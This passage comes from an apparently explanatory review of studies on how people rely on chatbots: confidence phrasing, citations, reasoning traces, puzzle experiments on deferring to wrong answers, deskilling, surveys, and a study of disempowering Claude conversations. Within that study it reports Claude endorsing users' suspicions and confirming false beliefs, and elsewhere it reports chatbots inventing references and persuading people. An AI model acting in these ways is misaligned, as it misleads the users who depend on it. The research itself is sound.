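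Users also have to guess why the chatbot is hedging. Most participants thought the system couldn't find a clear answer, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. If a company adds the same cautious phrase to every medical reply, that minority is right, and users can't learn anything from the phrase about a particular answer.

### The same phrase in different contexts

People respond strongly to expressions of confidence when they have little other information. Participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. But in *REL-A.I*, a set of nine studies with 450 participants, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that these rates vary.

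An earlier version of the work, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), describes three of these experiments, which took the form of a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I believe it's", but not the answer. They could either rely on the AI or say that they would look the answer up. Players who relied on the AI gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scored nothing. The points didn't affect their pay.

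In one experiment, each player dealt with two AIs. One alternated between certain and fairly confident phrases, and the other between fairly confident and doubtful ones. Players relied on the fairly confident phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the AI that also used doubtful ones. "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from a speaker who usually expresses doubt than from one who usually sounds certain. A user who switches chatbots may therefore misread the new one's phrases until its habits become familiar.

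Players also relied on fairly confident phrases more often for college mathematics (59% of the time) than for law (50%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation, and considered this a mistake for the language models of 2024. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so the extra reliance may now be reasonable.

The best-known result is about greetings. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, phrases such as "I'm happy to help!" make a chatbot seem more competent and lead people to rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 version, the 30% is a difference in reliance between players who differed in how competent they found the greeting AI. The greetings themselves raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. As in the experiments on humanlike style, the link between perceptions and reliance doesn't show how the cue itself affects reliance.

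Since the players never saw an answer, these experiments probably exaggerate the importance of phrasing. In a real conversation, users can also judge whether the answer makes sense.

### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together. Each of 308 people answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details supporting the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

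The table's first two columns of figures are the researchers' results. The last two, calculated from those results, show how many questions people would get right with a chatbot that is right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that is right 90% of the time.

| The reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct, if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
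|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links raised agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. With an AI as unreliable as Theta, links alone give the best result. With one that is right 90% of the time, explanations would do more good than links, because there are many more right answers to accept. This projection assumes that people would respond to a reliable chatbot as they did to Theta, which they may not. The questions were also unusual. The researchers had chosen ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, which is why participants found wrong answers more convincing than right ones when they came without explanations or links.

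An explanation is useful to someone who can check its steps. Its presence alone is not evidence that the answer is right, because a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Kim and colleagues, for example, generated explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

Asking a chatbot for further explanation may not help much. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

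A link lets a user compare the reply with something the chatbot didn't write, but 189 of the 308 people who had links never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. As in Liao and Sundar's experiment, those who checked chose to do so and may have been more careful to begin with. This doesn't affect the measured benefit of providing links, because the researchers assigned the links at random.

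Those links were close to the best case, since they all led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Real chatbots do worse. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources didn't support, and in which ChatGPT invented references. Those studies tested older systems, but a real page on the right subject can still fail to support a claim. The chatbot that told Dana most people leave within a year of accepting a counter-offer might have linked to a genuine article on counter-offers that contains no such figure, and she would find out only by reading it. People who treat the link itself as a sign of quality will find a bad citation as reassuring as a good one. Links also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

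### Contradictions within a reply

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that its answer is wrong. Theta's wrong reply about Brazil began with "yes" but later put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the 12 right ones did. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

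The contradictions arose by accident and on only three questions, so people may have been more likely to doubt those answers anyway. Still, a contradiction is the most dependable clue in this group, because two statements that contradict each other can't both be true. Its absence means much less, since nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent. Users also have to notice the contradiction, and most people who saw one still accepted the wrong answer, even though the replies were short and needed only simple arithmetic.

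### Watching a chatbot "think"

Many chatbots now display text while they prepare a reply. It may be a version of the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, or a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested statements of aims. They asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and a chatbot based on GPT-4o made a suggestion for each. Some people first saw five seconds of "thinking" in which the chatbot promised empathy, others saw "thinking" in which it promised expert, evidence-based guidance, and the rest saw none.

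People who saw the promise of expertise gave the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 from those who saw no thinking. One participant called the result a logical answer that the chatbot had taken time to work out. But the "thinking" contained no reasoning about the problem, and the researchers had used the same instructions to generate the suggestions for all three groups. Ratings of competence didn't rise significantly. Only one of the four statements behind the understanding-and-trust score mentioned trust. The experiment didn't measure whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it, so it shows that a statement of good intentions can improve people's opinion of a chatbot, but not that it causes overreliance.

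A real reasoning trace gives readers more to check, such as its assumptions and arithmetic. But it may not show how the model reached its answer, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) states that it does not treat traces as faithful records of a model's computation. Readers also miss errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. Those who overlooked the flaw trusted the model about as much as people who read sound reasoning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

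In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display a model's reasoning, a few participants became more doubtful after seeing the model check itself repeatedly. It is unclear whether their doubt was justified, because participants judged nearly all of the easy answers correctly with every display.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, give a reason not to read much into the tone of a reasoning trace. They compared the assertiveness of the wording with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, and found a poor match in seven openly available models. Training a model to reason didn't by itself improve the match, although the three estimates often disagreed with one another. Their figures also allow a comparison between wording and accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a small DeepSeek model's reasoning scored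 0.67 for assertiveness on a set of legal questions, where it got 76% right, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it got only 6% right.

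## Experiments on reasoning with a chatbot at hand

A user who can't tell from a reply whether it is right may still be able to solve the problem alone. To test how often people do this when a chatbot is available, researchers have given them puzzles, fraction problems and film trivia, sometimes with a chatbot set up to give wrong answers. People who asked the chatbot for an answer usually accepted it. Those who had been getting answers did worse than others when they had to continue without help. Chatbots that explain, ask questions or argue have produced better results, though several of those tests were small.

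### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded because many people know the originals. Each puzzle has a tempting answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle in the test, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together 120.

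Most participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the same page as the puzzle. They could ignore it or ask it for help. They could also talk to it about unrelated subjects such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards, as Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Hidden instructions controlled only its answer to the puzzle on the page. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one (10 cents, for the bat-and-ball puzzle), with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

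The experiments grew out of a theory by Shaw and Nave. It builds on the distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and adds AI as a "System 3" outside the head. In cognitive offloading, a person gives AI part of a task but still judges the result, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so they never use System 2.

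The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include puzzles on which people with access never asked the chatbot anything, which made up nearly half of the total.

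### How often people followed a wrong answer

When people in the laboratory used the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports this figure, and Hackaday's *Are we surrendering our thinking to machines* (2026) rounds it to 80%. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 puzzle attempts, the rate was 73.2%. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of these cases, and rejected it but made a different mistake in the other 7.1%.

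The chatbot's wrong answers were the errors that the puzzles tempt people to make anyway, though Hackaday describes them as obviously wrong. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If 100 people ask about a puzzle and get the wrong answer, about 80 of them will adopt it at the laboratory rate. If the 100 are typical solvers, about 54 of them would have failed on their own, so the chatbot has misled about 26 people and given the other adopters an error they would have made without it. It has misled fewer if the people who ask are weaker solvers than average.

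Shaw and Nave count all 80 as cases of cognitive surrender, based only on the final answers. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it is counted the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the puzzle. The 73.2% is a good measure of how often the chatbot's wrong answer became the final answer, but the share of people who accepted one with minimal scrutiny is probably lower.

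People with a chatbot were also more confident, rating their overall confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without one. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and raised average accuracy by only about 5 points, to 51%. People who happened to face more puzzles with a faulty chatbot weren't detectably less confident.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

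In a further experiment with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no time limit. In another with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each right answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had solved it. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on six puzzles and had to do one without it. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. Regular users are people who opened the chat on at least two puzzles.

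| Condition | Everyone, without the chatbot | Regular users, chatbot right | Regular users, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No pay for right answers, no feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Pay for right answers and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

The deadline lowered accuracy in every condition, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. People followed wrong advice about as often with a deadline (72% of the time) as without one (75%). Hurried users whose chatbot was correct still did far better than unhurried people working alone.

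Pay and feedback made people more discerning. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20%, and accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%. If they had only become more suspicious in general, they would have accepted fewer right answers too. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants who got one always got the other. Chatbot users in ordinary life often get neither.

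Even these participants did worse when the chatbot was wrong. They solved 64% of puzzles without it, and the regular users among them solved 41% when it was wrong, a gap of 23 points. Without pay and feedback, the gap was about 16 points. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation protected people from the chatbot's errors. Motivation made them better at the puzzles, but a faulty chatbot undid much of that improvement.

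People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to follow them. These are correlations, and the people who resisted the tempting answer might have done so with no chatbot present.

### Is it sensible to defer?

Shaw and Nave didn't tell participants how often they had made the chatbot give wrong answers. Someone who has used ChatGPT for months and found it usually right may reasonably accept its answer to a small puzzle, and an experimenter who then rigs that answer has shown only that people can be deceived.

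The arithmetic supports this objection. Given the accuracy rates measured in the laboratory, people with a chatbot do better on average than people without one as long as the chatbot is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If it were right 97% of the time, they would solve about 70% of the puzzles instead of 46%. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a machine can be the best policy when it is more accurate. Nave told The Capitol Forum that when the AI is right, which it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it". The rise in confidence also fits the objection, because people who think they have a dependable source should be more confident in the answer.

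Shaw and Nave's reply relies on the experiment with feedback. If people had followed the chatbot only because they thought it was accurate, seeing it fail should have made them defer to it less. It did, but they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants saw few failures compared with months of good experience. Someone who asked the chatbot about half of the six puzzles and got wrong answers to half of those saw only one or two failures, sometimes near the end.

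A better reply is that participants could have checked the answer in a few seconds by adding 10 cents to 110. Deference makes most sense when checking would be more trouble than a mistake. Participants whose pay didn't depend on their answers had little reason to spend even those seconds. But people also use AI when it saves them nothing. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people said they would use AI for 20% of a set of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate was 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using it saved time or effort. Habit or a wish for reassurance must explain some of this use.

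Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to answer the objection by choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. When the experiment was repeated with wrong answers written in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%.

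In another experiment, with no money at stake, people with access to AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was higher, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, but people with AI still declined to answer only 2% of the time. In a later experiment, reminding participants of the stakes before every question raised this to 8%, compared with 41% for people without AI. The results were similar when the advice appeared without being requested.

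Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot wasn't reliable. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person knows at the time, and these participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the chatbot would get wrong. Three stronger models that the researchers tried often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest one, so delegating to those models would often have worked well.

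The experiments are better evidence that having an answer available stops people from saying "I don't know". Nobody can deduce the colour of a uniform, so participants who hadn't noticed it could only guess, ask or admit ignorance. Their choice hardly matters in a film quiz. But admitting ignorance about the dose of a medicine leads people to ask a pharmacist, and a fluent answer may stop them from asking.

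### Working alone after getting help

Deferring to a chatbot may also make people worse at working without it, which their accuracy with the chatbot doesn't measure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans that tested how people did after the chatbot was taken away. In the first, participants had 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided. The session took about 13 minutes.

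Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
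| Fractions, with a test at the start | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences between groups in the first experiment are probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. This rule worked only in the group without AI, because people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The group without AI shrank by about a quarter and the AI group by about 3%, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

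The evidence that people solve fewer problems after the AI is taken away is fairly good, with a significant difference in all three experiments. The evidence that they give up more easily comes mainly from the reading experiment, the smallest of the three. Both effects could come partly from missed practice. People without AI had just worked through a dozen problems and seen the solution to each one they got wrong, while many in the AI group had worked through almost none. If so, the AI group missed practice that improved the other group's ability, rather than losing ability of their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, but they didn't test this. They tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the experiments don't show whether the effects last until the next day.

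How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI, which solved 77%. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 12% who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%. Neither they nor the group without AI got help, so the difference between them must come from the people themselves. Those who asked for hints may also have been more determined to begin with, even though all of the groups had done about equally well on the starting test.

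An earlier trial that Liu and colleagues cite avoids this problem. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high school students ordinary GPT-4 during mathematics practice and others a version set up as a tutor. The students with ordinary GPT-4 did worse on a later test taken without it, and the tutor version reduced the harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports that students using generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. It attributes this to chatbots being able to work out the method as well as do the arithmetic, while a calculator leaves the method to the student.

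### Overestimating one's own work

People who get help from a chatbot may also misjudge how well they have done. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people usually do without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. The three-point gain is less certain than the overestimate because the unaided scores came from an earlier group, whereas the overestimate compares each person's guess with their own score.

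Using a chatbot doesn't always make people overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Every group guessed too low, by 0.9 of a question without AI and by 0.5 with AI that had no extra features. The differences between groups could be due to chance. People's confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well in every group, with average discrimination scores of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Test difficulty may explain part of the conflict between the two studies, since people tend to overrate themselves on hard tests and underrate themselves on easy ones.

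### Chatbots that ask questions or argue

The chatbots in these experiments mostly gave people what they asked for. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) describes one that draws on expert knowledge, asks questions to make users reflect, and also gives advice. In a laboratory study with 80 people, it guided them through important decisions better than three alternatives: a chatbot that only asked questions, one that only gave advice, and one that did neither. The study is small, but its users did better when the questions came with some expertise, whereas the argument from reflective use would imply that questions are enough.

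*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares Park and colleagues' assistant to the study modes that OpenAI and Google have added to ChatGPT and Gemini. The similarity doesn't show that those modes work, and a student who wants the answer can switch them off.

Other designs leave the AI's answer in place and add an objection to it. In *"It makes you think"*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help. Some of them also saw "provocations", short notes that criticised the AI's suggestions and offered alternatives. The notes prompted some participants to think more critically. The study is too small to show whether provocations lead to better decisions, but it gives reason to run a larger one. The test of a Socratic chatbot that Ghosh and colleagues review was larger, and its results were also encouraging.

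In the largest experiment with a clear benefit, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*) asked over 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against their specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the chatbot's claims true.

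The chatbot persuaded people with facts, so this experiment doesn't fit the idea that a chatbot should ask questions instead of answering them. Participants had already done some thinking, and the chatbot gave them evidence against their stated reasons. But the researchers had decided in advance which side it would take, and a chatbot with the opposite instructions might use the same method to spread a false belief. Marcoccia and colleagues cite this experiment among their reasons for concern, along with studies in which language models persuaded people of misinformation.

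### Aiding thought and replacing it

Evidence from education mostly agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for people who took hints. A Stanford review that Education Week described in November 2026 found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. Only a small share of the papers reviewed could test cause and effect. Neither use helped consistently, so a tool that offers explanations still needs evidence that its students learn.

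Users still have something to work out when they ask a chatbot for a hint, a practice problem, an explanation of a failed attempt or the evidence against their own view, and these uses aid thinking. Asking for the finished answer before attempting the problem replaces thinking. The randomised trials support the second claim better than the first, because most of the evidence for hints and questions comes from small groups or from people who chose to use the chatbot that way. The same request can also either aid or replace thinking, depending on how the user treats the response. "Explain step by step" helps students who compare the steps with their own attempt, but students who copy the steps out are using them as a finished answer.

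Letting a tool do the thinking isn't always a loss. Nave pointed out to The Capitol Forum that people no longer wash clothes by hand or navigate without a map on a screen, and few of them miss it. An accountant who will always have a spreadsheet can let it add up the columns, but a twelve-year-old who has a chatbot do fractions will need that skill for algebra the following year and may not realize they lack it until then.

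## Surveys, usage records and individual cases

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, set up the chatbot and often planted its mistakes. Other researchers have studied ordinary use by surveying people or classifying real conversations, and courts and journalists have documented individual cases in detail. Many people say they accept AI output unchecked, and those who use or trust it most tend to report thinking least critically, although this evidence can't show that chatbots cause the difference. Individual cases show what checking an answer would have required and whether anybody did it, but not how common a mistake is.

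### Confidence and checking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. All of them used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI for a task. They rated how confident they were that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output, and reported whether they had thought critically.

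*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises findings that workers who were more confident in the AI's ability reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the output, reported more. General trust in AI didn't predict critical thinking. That is plausible, because someone can have a low opinion of AI in general and still accept its summary of a meeting without checking it.

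Thinking less critically about some tasks can be reasonable, because it saves effort for the tasks that need it. A worker who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email has good reason to be confident and little to examine. Microsoft Research, which ran the survey with Carnegie Mellon University, says that people may review output less critically when a task seems unimportant but evaluate it more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. But Lee and colleagues relied on workers' own accounts and didn't independently measure whether the output was right, so they couldn't distinguish well-founded from misplaced confidence.

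*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) is a much larger survey that asked directly about unchecked use. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. The first figure covers trivial tasks as well as serious ones, so it doesn't measure overreliance. The second could easily be too low, since people who don't check AI output may not notice their mistakes.

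### What Americans tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and about four in ten used them to search for information. About one in five adults felt very or extremely confident using a chatbot. That is roughly two in five chatbot users. The confidence question was about using chatbots in general, so it doesn't show how many people think they can spot a wrong answer.

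Concern about accuracy was one of the main reasons non-users gave for avoiding chatbots. Some non-users still read AI answers, though. Six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another one in ten weren't sure whether they had. Only 49% used chatbots, so at least one adult in ten reads the summaries without using a chatbot.

Younger adults were both the most frequent users and the most pessimistic. Two thirds of those under 30 used chatbots, but 48% of that age group expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 14% who expected it to do good. Their doubts concern society more than the accuracy of chatbots' replies. Still, a poll covering only opinions of AI would give a misleading idea of who uses it.

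*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one health-related reason. A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information very or extremely helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful.

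People seem to mean something other than accuracy when they call chatbots' health information helpful. In an earlier Pew survey that Healthcare Dive described in April 2026, 18% rated chatbots as very or extremely accurate on health, while nearly half found them very convenient. The two surveys defined users differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. A reply can help someone understand a lab result or prepare questions for a doctor even if they don't fully believe it, which would be reflective use. It would be more worrying if people doubted the information but still skipped the doctor because of it, and neither set of figures shows how many did.

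### Students, searchers and technology workers

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026). The students answered questions about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of mind: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why an answer is right, and thinking critically about evidence and alternatives.

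Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less desire to understand. A student whose use was one standard deviation above average was predicted to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection, 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on wanting to understand. Students with more experience of AI showed the same pattern.

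Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' habits of thought and the weaker habits lead to more use. They acknowledge that a survey taken at a single time can't show causes. Some of the questionnaires also agreed closely, which is another reason for caution. Trust and reflection reached 0.84 on a statistic that should stay below 0.90 if two questionnaires measure different things. By that rule they are separate, but a student's general attitude to studying may have influenced the answers to both.

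*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) compared survey responses from 113 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google every day with those from 60 who used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT 4.3 for trustworthiness and 4.0 for humanlike qualities, while the other group rated it 3.5 and 3.0. When asked whether they would prefer ChatGPT for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information", the daily ChatGPT users averaged 3.5, slightly on the side of agreement, and the others averaged 2.7.

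The answers to that last question are hard to interpret. Someone who agrees may have in mind one small error a month or one serious error a day, and agreeing in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. The link between trust and humanlikeness also appeared in the experiments by Cohn and by Reani, but adding humanlike cues had no detectable effect on overall trust. People who use ChatGPT daily may come to see it as human, or may have chosen it because they liked it from the start.

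For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven online focus groups in late 2023 with 30 American tech workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. Even these workers disagreed about what makes AI humanlike. They saw a wide range of dangers in humanlikeness, for users, for their own professions and for society. They had little guidance on how to deal with those dangers and relied on their own experience to fill the gaps.

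The researchers, who work at Google, separate humanlike design from anthropomorphism because either can occur without the other. For example, people see a sad face in a car's headlights although no designer put it there. A company that wants users to be less impressed by its chatbot may therefore find that removing the name and the emojis is not enough. Only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models, so the discussions provide little evidence about the people who decide how chatbots sound.

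### Why these surveys can't show cause

Suppose that 100 students enjoy hard thinking, another 100 avoid it, and chatbots have no effect on either group. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use a chatbot daily, then 70% of daily users avoid hard thinking, compared with 30% of everyone else. A survey would find a strong link between chatbot use and avoiding hard thinking, even though chatbot use didn't cause the avoidance. Choudhuri and colleagues' results could reflect this kind of existing difference between students, a real effect of AI, or both.

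Asking the same students again a year later would help to show which came first, but it would still rely on their own accounts. People who accept an answer without thinking may not notice, and those who value critical thinking may believe they do more of it than they do. The randomised experiments with fractions and reading avoid both problems, but they lasted only minutes. Surveys are weak evidence, but they are still some of the main evidence on habits that form over years.

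### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of real conversations don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

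A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information |
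| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe risk to beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The overall rate is low partly because software development, where the figure was below 1%, accounted for about 40% of all Claude use.

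In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude usually endorsed something the user already suspected and rarely invented facts outright. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it, and few checked its answers. Some asked what a partner or colleague was secretly thinking, which Claude could not determine. Many of these conversations grew more extreme.

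Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate collection of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. So did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief, which makes sense because such users don't know the belief is false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and later wrote that it "wasn't me".

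The percentages are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They checked the model's ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. Even a low error rate can also distort the count of rare events. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%.

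The ratings mostly describe the risk of harm rather than harm that occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% it found signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message is counted only if they return to the same conversation and mention it.

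### Habits that a chat log can and can't show

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) starts from a list of 24 behaviours that two professors consider signs of skilled AI use. Conversations show only 11 of these behaviours, such as stating a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The other 13, such as telling colleagues that AI helped with a piece of work, happen elsewhere. The researchers had a model mark each of the 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

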